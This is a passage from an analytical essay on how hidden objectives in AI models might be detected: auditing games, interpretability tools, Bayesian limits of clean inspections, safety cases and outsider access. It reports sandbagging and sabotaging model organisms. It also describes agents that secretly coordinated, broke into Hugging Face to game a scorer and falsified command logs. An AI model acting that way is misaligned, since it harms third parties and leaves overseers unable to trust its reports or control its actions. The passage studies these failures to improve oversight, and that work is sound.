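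In the practice round, where the red team made little effort to hide anything, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. Anthropic got a similar result when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to examine the results.

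He classified all five models correctly without using any internals. The automated tester alone had flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost that evidence by averaging its results over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other kinds of bad behaviour. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage. Behavioural testing can therefore work very well on a model that doesn't conceal anything. Tools for looking inside matter most when a model conceals its behaviour, but concealment also defeated many of those tools in AuditBench.

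### How far planted behaviour resembles the natural kind

All these success rates come from secrets that researchers planted. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by *narrow fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on examples of that one behaviour, which can leave obvious traces. For example, if a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, an auditor can read its activations just as it begins to answer and look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. A natural fault might develop gradually over months of varied training and leave no traces as obvious as these.

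*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters, using behaviours planted in several ways. For most behaviours, interpretability tools did much better on some versions than on others, and they succeeded less often than earlier work had suggested. Results varied similarly in AuditBench, where agents succeeded, on average across all the tools, 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An impressive result on one planted model may therefore depend more on how the model was trained than on the tool.

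Planted secrets can also be harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The red team in the UK game trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model token by token in order to defeat its opponents, an aim that ordinary training doesn't have. Because the red team built the sandbagging directly into the model, Cedar didn't have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could have read its plan. A model that worked out by itself when to underperform might leave more evidence.

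Lie-detection researchers also can't be sure that their test cases resemble real ones, since a staged theft may feel quite different from a real theft. AI auditors can at least test a tool on thousands of planted secrets under identical conditions. These tests show which tools work on which secrets, but not how much the model being audited resembles the test cases.

### Testing the tools on unplanned behaviour

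Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a way to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. The investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts.

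Karvonen and colleagues tested auditors on questions with known answers without planting any behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also query one of three tools that read the target model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, or *natural language autoencoders*, which are pairs of networks that turn an activation into text and back. Opus's predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for both target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to get more out of the tools.

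The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the conversation, but it hardly ever connected the two. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Some readings helped, such as one that the model was thinking of a number between "min" and "max", but in other cases the tool missed important information or misled Opus, which offset the gains.

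This is strong evidence that present tools add little when someone wants to know why a model did something fairly simple, but weaker evidence about hidden aims. Karvonen and colleagues had to choose behaviours that an edit to the prompt could switch on or off, and a hidden aim may not depend on any single phrase. They also had to bar Opus from changing activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence about steering or patching, which can test a cause directly.

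The tools are still improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a natural language autoencoder could reveal that a hint had misled a model, or that the model had made something up without saying so. They improved the results by letting the tool read several layers and positions at once, and they reduced the number of false claims it made. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made the tool worse at some of the auditing tests.

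### Discoveries in released models

Companies have found behaviours in their own models that nobody planted, though often without examining the models' internals. Before Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, an AI agent held hundreds of probing conversations with them. Among other things, it noticed a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations between copies of the model drifted into gratitude and mystical language. The same agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but a person had to read many harmless transcripts to pick out the ones that mattered. OpenAI also noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive tendencies in behavioural tests.

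Interpretability has also explained some strange behaviour. In 2026, Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to investigate four cases. In one, a model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool pointed to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result and gave the right answer, apparently because it had already worked out the sum itself.

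Karvonen and colleagues examined the four cases and found that Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This is the elicitation confounder in a production model. The explanations may still be right, and a tool that picks out one of several plausible guesses is still useful, but the cases don't show that anyone needed white-box access to come up with the explanations.

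The strongest example of a finding about behaviour that nobody planted is still Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested. A reader of its transcripts could have guessed that recognising tests improved its behaviour, but only an intervention could show this effect.

Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, as when it suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had added the "No_macro_used" line to hide what it was doing. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, discuss such claims in a blog post about their results. They still consider the tools valuable, partly because the behaviours in safety reports are more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may show up more clearly in activations. But they note that many of the claims describe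 what a model believed. A report that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction, for example, is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction, and activations alone provide limited evidence of that. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, though they concede that a clean test is often hard to design. They also suggest that safety reports separate findings anyone could get from the transcript from findings that required the tool, which most published case studies don't do.

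## What a clean inspection proves

Auditors in most of these games knew there was probably something to find. An inspector of a newly trained model doesn't know that, and will often find nothing. How much that result is worth depends on how likely a hidden objective was beforehand and how often the inspection would miss one.

### Counting the models that pass

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models of some kind have a hidden objective, and that an inspection catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The inspection then passes 20 models with a hidden objective and 855 without one, so 20 of the 875 models that pass, or 2.3%, have a hidden objective.

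Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any set of figures:

P = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P is the probability that a model which passed has a hidden objective, and p is the probability before the inspection. The catch rate c is the share of hidden objectives that the inspection finds, and f is the false-alarm rate.

A fall in risk from 10% to 2.3% would be useful to a company deciding whether a model should answer customers' emails, but far too small for Shulman's automated army. If a government wanted the remaining risk to be at most 1 in 10,000, the catch rate would have to be about 99.9% with the same p and f. Fewer false alarms would hardly help, because an inspection that caught 80% and never raised a false alarm would still leave a risk of 2.2%.

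The formula applies equally to people. The table assumes that one person in ten is lying and uses the error rates given earlier for the polygraph and unaided judgement.

| Method | Catch rate | False alarms | Still guilty after passing | Guilty if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined inspection of a model | 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Polygraph, threshold set to catch most liars | 80% | 16% | 2.6% | 36% |
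| Polygraph, threshold set to spare most truthful people | 20% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 85% |
| Judgement without instruments | 47% | 39% | 8.8% | 12% |

Passing the imagined inspection is hardly more reassuring than passing the stricter polygraph test, since both miss a fifth of the guilty. The inspection's advantage is that its positive results are more often correct. The comparison overstates the polygraph's accuracy if the person is a trained spy. It may also overstate the inspection's, because the inspection figures are only an illustration and nobody has measured real ones.

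### The missing catch rate

The best tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs, but no one knows the catch rate for hidden objectives that arise in ordinary training. To measure it, researchers would need many models known to have acquired such an objective. Most known cases would be ones that some method had already caught, so the measured rate would be too high. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have the same flaw.

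Even a perfect record on a few cases proves little. Kozel and colleagues' scanner caught all nine people who had committed a staged crime, but a method that catches only 72% of culprits would do the same about one time in twenty. By the same standard, an inspection would have to catch about 3,000 different hidden objectives without a miss to demonstrate a catch rate of at least 99.9%. Catching all 14 of AuditBench's planted behaviours would demonstrate a rate of at least about 81%.

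Doubt about whether the test cases resemble real ones can matter more than the measured catch rate. Suppose an inspection catches 99.9% of planted objectives, but auditors think there is a 5% chance that it misses all natural ones. The average catch rate is then about 95%, and a clean result leaves a risk of 0.6%, almost 60 times the government's limit. Testing on more planted objectives would not reduce that 5%.

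The starting probability of a hidden objective is also a matter of opinion. Belrose, who expects gradient descent to remove secret plans, would put it well below 10%, and her critics might put it far higher. If an inspection has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result divides the odds of a hidden objective by 4.75. A starting probability of 1% falls to 0.2%, and one of 50% falls to 17%. Two of Shulman's rival factions could therefore watch the same inspection, agree on its accuracy and still disagree about whether to trust the AI.

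### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but in 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind. The argument for his earlier belief is that a clever deceiver can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Amodei hopes for a reliable check-up of models for similar reasons.

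Nanda thinks people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a standard they don't apply to interpretability. He doubts that either approach will give high reliability for superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any human) without a major breakthrough. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Some of Nanda's reasons concern the catch rate. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools have errors that make them miss things, and researchers can misinterpret what the tools do find. A model also seems to combine machinery clean enough to explain with a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. The idle part of the doubling model would belong in the tail.

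Nanda also points out that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their explanations against. They use substitutes of varying quality, so they can't tell how much they have understood. This makes it especially hard to prove that something is absent. An inspector who has explained 99% of a model may have missed deception in the other 1%, and nobody knows whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate a hidden objective in a model that has one.

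Most of the best results come from toy models or from language models that are already out of date, and applying the inspection methods to larger models will probably require AI assistants, which make mistakes too. A capable future model might also learn to arrange its computations so that inspectors can't interpret them with their tools.

Nanda's reasons are strongest as a description of present tools, and the evidence since he wrote mostly supports them. He also predicts that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, though he says he isn't very confident in this. He explicitly excludes AI systems that do the research themselves from this prediction. He can't reason well about what thousands of years of expert work in a data centre might produce, and he thinks such work could well happen before superintelligence arrives. These systems could, for example, examine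 every feature in an autoencoder in detail, although he would rather they worked on ways to supervise other AI systems.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, are more optimistic. They argue that training on human ratings changes a model's outputs without checking the reasoning behind them, and that mechanistic interpretability can give auditors, certifiers and insurers causal evidence. They want developers to build models for inspection from the start, with separable components and permanent logs. They concede that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model fails under scrutiny. Their proposal fits Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's condition that an institution would select its AI systems partly for being interpretable, but it doesn't help much with models already built in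 the usual way.

### Several imperfect checks

Nanda still wants researchers to work on interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. He uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer has holes but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. A method can therefore be useful without being more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

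If a second inspection is as accurate as the first imagined one and its errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 0.5% chance of a hidden objective. Passing five such inspections brings the chance below 1 in 10,000. But about 23% of models without a hidden objective would fail at least one of the five, so the developer would need a reliable way to clear them. Independence is also hard to achieve. If two inspections each miss 20% of hidden objectives, and half of the ones each misses are also missed by the other, a model that passes both has a 1.2% chance of a hidden objective. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second adds almost nothing. Five interpretability tools that all look for the concept of deception in activations may miss many of the same hidden objectives, whereas a probe and a long-term record of the model's conduct probably have fewer misses in common.

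Nanda suggests using low-compute probes as a first layer that triggers more compute-intensive checks. OpenAI now does something similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read its models' activations at every token the models generate while using tools. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

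In 2025 Nanda thought reading the chain of thought was probably a better first investment than interpretability. The case for that is weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes checks that don't depend on the model's own words more valuable.

### Proving something about a network

A mathematical proof could cover every input at once, including those no inspector would think to try. Suppose that the two inputs of the network with eight weights can take any value from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many pairs. It is still possible to prove that the output never exceeds 1:

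- If A + B is at most 1, the second middle neuron is 0, so the output is A + B, which is at most 1.
- If A + B is more than 1, the second middle neuron is A + B − 1, so the output is A + B − 2(A + B − 1). This equals 2 − (A + B), which is less than 1.

The proof also works if someone changes the −2 to −1, because the network's output in the second case is then exactly 1. A proof establishes only the property someone chose to state, and here that property holds with or without the edit.

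There were two cases because one neuron could be either on or off. With n such neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of this kind is *NP-complete*. In practice, every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The worst case doesn't always occur, and a good program can rule out many combinations early. Katz and colleagues' program checked networks with 300 neurons from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. One property it checked was that the score for the advice "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Later programs can handle much larger networks, mostly to check whether a small change to an image could change its label. Language models are even harder to check. Llama-3.1-8B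 has about 459,000 neurons in the second stages of its layers and uses them again for each token. Its attention stages also multiply activations together, so its calculation doesn't divide neatly into simple cases.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about a model's accuracy by first understanding the model. They called the results *compact proofs*. They trained 151 tiny models, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer could check them all and find the exact accuracy. They wanted to prove that a model's accuracy was at least some figure with much less calculation.

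If an explanation shows that a model attends most to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to, a proof can check those two tendencies in the weights without running the model on every list. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of the proofs with the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations led to guarantees closer to the true accuracy.

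Requiring a proof partly answers Nanda's complaint about ground truth, because a false explanation won't support a valid proof of good performance. But a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that many small errors with no apparent pattern, each harmless by itself, together made the guarantee much weaker. A large language model would have far more of these errors.

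Even a strong guarantee of this kind would not rule out a hidden objective. If a proof showed that one of the tiny models was right on at least 95% of inputs, the model could still be wrong on up to about 839,000, and a disloyal model might need only one. A proof about motives would also need a mathematical definition of a hidden objective and a precise description of the situations the model could meet, and nobody has either. Researchers might one day prove something narrower, such as that a model never gives more than a certain probability to a certain command, but the model could still do harm with a different command. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

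Theoretical work has also shown that some planted behaviour can escape detection even by an inspector with full access to a model.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage serious risks without proofs of this kind. Companies in these industries often have to write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Evidence that falls short of proof can support such an argument if the writer explains what each piece is meant to establish.

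*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of today's AI could argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a more dangerous system, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that it will not use its abilities to do harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups: inability, control, trustworthiness, and, for much more powerful AI, the advice of credible AI advisers. A clean inspection mainly supports an argument from trustworthiness.

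In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and undermine its own tests. The first relies on interpretability and shows how much a developer would have to establish. In it, the developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and uses a weaker model to label the features. Staff then pick out features that suggest danger, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If one of the most worrying features becomes active during use, the software ends the session. Before release, the developer also steers the model to believe that a test is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and checks that it doesn't behave worse.

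The developer then has to show that these measures would work. In three deliberately misaligned models, the dangerous features must be active whenever the model misbehaves and inactive otherwise, and switching them off must stop the misbehaviour. A red team that knows the method, but not the particular features, must also fail to build a saboteur that gets past it. The developer must never train the model against these features, in case it learns to avoid activating them.

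The sketch proposes a way to argue that a model has no hidden objective. The developer measures how few training examples it takes to plant a backdoor on purpose, then trains the autoencoder on enough data to learn any feature that appears that often. A hidden objective that arises by accident should need more examples than one planted deliberately, so the autoencoder ought to learn its features too. The argument depends on that assumption, and the experiment might show that the autoencoder needs an impractical amount of data.

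Anthropic lists other weaknesses. A feature for harmful intent would also activate when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort. Features might change meaning in a long conversation. The weaker model that labels the features might not understand the subtlest ones, and a model clever enough to understand them might be untrustworthy. The same problem limits how much Nanda's future AI researchers could help. Anthropic judged that none of its three sketches fully succeeded. All the evidence in the first was hypothetical, and real experiments since then, such as AuditBench, have mostly been less favourable.

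The second sketch accepts that the model may be hostile and tries to limit what it can do. It relies on the formula

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe if misaligned)

An inspection reduces the chance that a model has a hidden objective, while monitoring and restricted access reduce the chance that such a model causes a catastrophe. If a clean inspection leaves a 2.3% chance of a hidden objective and the safeguards would stop 99% of attempts at catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1 in 4,400. That is much closer to 1 in 10,000 than the inspection gets alone, and neither the inspection nor the safeguards had to reach 99.9%. But the 99% must hold for models with hidden objectives that passed the inspection, and these may be unusually good at avoiding safeguards too.

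In the third sketch, the developer examines the effects of each stage of training to rule out particular ways a model could become malign. Anthropic, which produced the sketches, would prefer to show directly that a model is not malign, but said it knew of no promising way to do this in general. This is a significant concession about premise 3 from a company that invests heavily in interpretability.

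### Safety cases in practice

As a trial, Anthropic later wrote a complete case about the risk of misalignment in its existing models, and described the exercise as "uncharted territory" for the field. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the case for Claude Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine representative routes to catastrophe. At that pace, a company that releases a new model every month or two could not finish one case before the next model was ready, unless it reused most of the argument.

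On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced ("frontier") models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

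The guidelines cover training a model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. Developers should measure how often a model recognises tests and set limits that would block further progress. They should also keep the model's transcripts where nobody can alter them, and stop automated graders from seeing the chain of thought so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning.

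The proposal requires much less of interpretability than Anthropic's first sketch does. None of the headings Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* concerns reading a model's internals, although OpenAI's monitoring does use classifiers on activations. Mowshowitz thinks following the whole list would greatly improve on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also wary of enumerating risks, since a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

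OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, starts from the fact that nobody can test a model in every possible situation. The company uses fixed tests, observation of the model at work, and AI auditors that adapt their attempts to draw out bad behaviour. It plans to make the auditors a core source of evidence for its safety cases. All three methods examine behaviour, and OpenAI found that the tests can be unexpectedly misleading. Models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A clean test result may therefore understate how well a model behaves, depending partly on what the model thinks the test is for.

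OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that safety cases had become part of its process by November, and that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it therefore depends heavily on keeping models away from the live internet. It also brought in outside assessors to complement the cases. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims:

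1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims could all be true of a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. The fourth could rule that out if it held for every kind of reasoning the model might do, including reasoning it never writes down. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the models' internals at the same time, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training. To quantify the fourth claim, assessors would need examples of a model secretly planning against its developer. If they have only planted examples, they will measure the catch rate only for planted plans.

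## Which model was inspected, and by whom

An inspection covers one set of weights, running in one setup at the time. People who rely on the result usually deal with a slightly different system, because the developer may since have changed the model's instructions, given it new tools or trained it further. Most of them will also never see the model's internals, so they depend on the people who did.

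### The weights and what surrounds them

A company's AI product includes more than the model's weights. A program called a *harness* runs the model, puts the company's instructions ahead of whatever the user types, passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser, and returns the replies. Many products also add notes from earlier conversations to the model's input, and some have classifiers that block certain answers. All of this can change what the model does without changing its weights. For example, Santos-Grueiro's small model refused or complied depending on which setting its instructions mentioned.

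After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested how often a model breaks into computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. If an inspector found such break-ins in 1 of 10,000 runs of the version customers use, the same weights might produce them in 1 of 100 runs in the company's own laboratory.

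An agent's behaviour can also depend on other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that considered joining the attack, reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents that read similar messages judged the activity unethical and withdrew. An inspector who tests one copy of a model by itself would see neither reaction.

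Further training changes a model's weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They found that training on harmless data could also weaken it, though less. So if a hospital trains an inspected model on its own documents, nobody has inspected the resulting model. The same problem arises during development. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, so an inspection of a copy saved early in the run could have missed it.

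### Learning after deployment

The weights of most current language models stay fixed between releases. Byrnes, who expects future systems to keep learning while they work, wrote that reading the morning newspaper would be enough to make all earlier experiments on such a system invalid "or at least, open to question".

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, thought this was too strong. He imagined someone who had spent a year watching everything he did, reading his mind directly and running controlled experiments with his memory reset each time. That person's understanding of him would still be useful after he read a newspaper. Learning how much AGI might change the world had not altered how he walked or brushed his teeth, and had barely affected which people he felt safe around. A competent observer would also have tried to find out what kinds of news would change him more.

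Byrnes agreed about the newspaper. He meant only that the original argument for a conclusion no longer holds, and that the conclusion may well hold up when re-examined. But he thought the way a person's values change over years was a better comparison. He expects employers to want generalist AIs that learn each job as they go, much like a company founder, because there are too many combinations of skills to prepare a specialist in each.

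Sotala is probably right that most of what an inspector learns about a mind stays true. But an inspector cares about a few rare properties, and a system could keep 99.9% of its habits and still acquire a hidden objective. Finding out what triggers large changes would help, except with triggers that no tester can produce, such as the factors in Forethought's example.

An AI that keeps learning is still easier to check than a person in one way, because its developer can save a copy before and after, compare the two, and run the old tests on both. But if 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns separately, there are soon 10,000 different systems to inspect. Today's models can already change in a milder way, through the notes they keep between conversations, but an inspector can read those.

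### A fingerprint of the weights

An inspector can at least check that nobody has altered the file of weights by hashing it, a method Cankaya proposed for checking a model's activations. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns even the 16-gigabyte file for Llama-3.1-8B into a code of 64 characters. There are about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. If the inspector publishes the code, and someone later computes the same code from the file on the company's servers, that file is the one the inspector examined.

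An unchanged file of weights has the same dispositions it had before, and nothing comparable exists for people. A human fingerprint confirms that the person who turned up for work is the one who passed the background check, but that person's loyalties may have changed since.

Even if the code matches, the company's servers could be running a different file. To check this, an auditor would have to recompute a random sample of the company's records, as Cankaya proposes. The code also covers only the file. A company can leave the weights alone and load an *adapter*, a small separate set of weights that the software combines with the main ones during a run. The auditor could also take hashes of the adapter, the instructions and the harness, but not of the web pages the model will process or the other agents it will interact with.

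When two codes differ, the auditor can't tell how much the files differ. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes nearly every number but usually alters the behaviour only a little. An attacker might plant a backdoor by changing far fewer numbers. Either change produces a new code. A matching code is also no evidence that the original weights were trustworthy.

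### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could read every weight of the agents it was testing and all of their written reasoning, but it still took several days to learn that they had attacked another company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents, although OpenAI has not given them a way to communicate |
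| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity causes an outage. Its repairs also wipe the board |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of cybersecurity tests set up another board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
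| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cut off access that the agents had gained, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases this account on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

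Missing data doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning and used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. The people who led the response in July did not recognize the significance of what one team saw in late May. The alert on 19 July came from ordinary security monitoring, which detected odd activity on OpenAI's own systems.

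OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Even so, the agents had often written down what they were doing, and nobody was reading it.

### What the records established

Outsiders could reconstruct much of the attack from the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what its authors learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the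 message board.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, with its anti-hacking classifiers switched off for the tests.

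The records also show that many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase soon took part. They recognised that this was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

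In one respect the agents were far easier to investigate than a gang of 700 people would have been, because each agent left a running account of its reasoning. But the evidence consisted of words, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its actions. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore could not return an agent to the moment before it joined, remove the other agents' messages and see whether it still joined.

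In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, agents had also deliberately falsified the log of a command or its result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. An exact replay would not by itself expose a falsified result, because the model did read that result, and feeding the transcript back in would reproduce the same activations.

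Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. To read them, the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The dates it set excluded the earlier message boards and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement covered seven questions, and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. For their first visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received nearly 1,200 chosen by a simpler and broader search, and the return visits led them to revise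 their report substantially. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators took no payment and say that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and that METR wants outside experts to be able to analyse training data too in later investigations.

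### What outsiders can see

Outsiders had much less access a few years earlier. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, external audits of the leading companies' models had involved only black-box access and a little documentation.

Casper and colleagues also set out which techniques each level of access permits. Black-box access is enough to run test questions and try to provoke bad behaviour. With grey-box access, an auditor can use the model's probabilities for each next word to guide those attempts. Gradient-based searches, experiments on activations and fine-tuning require white-box or "de facto" white-box access. Studying how the developer trained the model requires outside-the-box access. They also warned that a developer who knows which black-box tests to expect can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

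Access has since grown, mostly through more documents, more conversations with staff and better black-box testing. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could publish.

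Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare this access with what governments ask for. They rank levels of access from behavioural testing, the lowest, to white-box access and beyond. For each law or guideline, they estimate the level its evidence assumes and the highest level independent evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the *audit gap*. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and discuss seven in detail. Each of the seven involved claims that outsiders could not check. Singapore's testing scheme did best, because many of its claims concern things like bias that ordinary tests can measure. California's law did worst. An earlier bill would have required a third party to judge each developer's safety, but the governor vetoed it and its replacement dropped the requirement.

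The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu list the same kinds of evidence (behavioural tests and documentation) for the European Union's law and California's, but consider the gap closable in Europe and not in California. They also leave out one-off arrangements, so the ratings don't reflect the deeper access that a few evaluators have negotiated since.

Like Santos-Grueiro, they argue that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of a hidden aim. They want evaluators to use probes, patching and comparisons of a model before and after training, but admit that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. Results like AuditBench's, in which the most successful tools were black-box, suggest that they are right to be cautious. Giving every evaluator the weights would close the audit gap, but nobody yet knows how to confirm that a model has no hidden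 objective.

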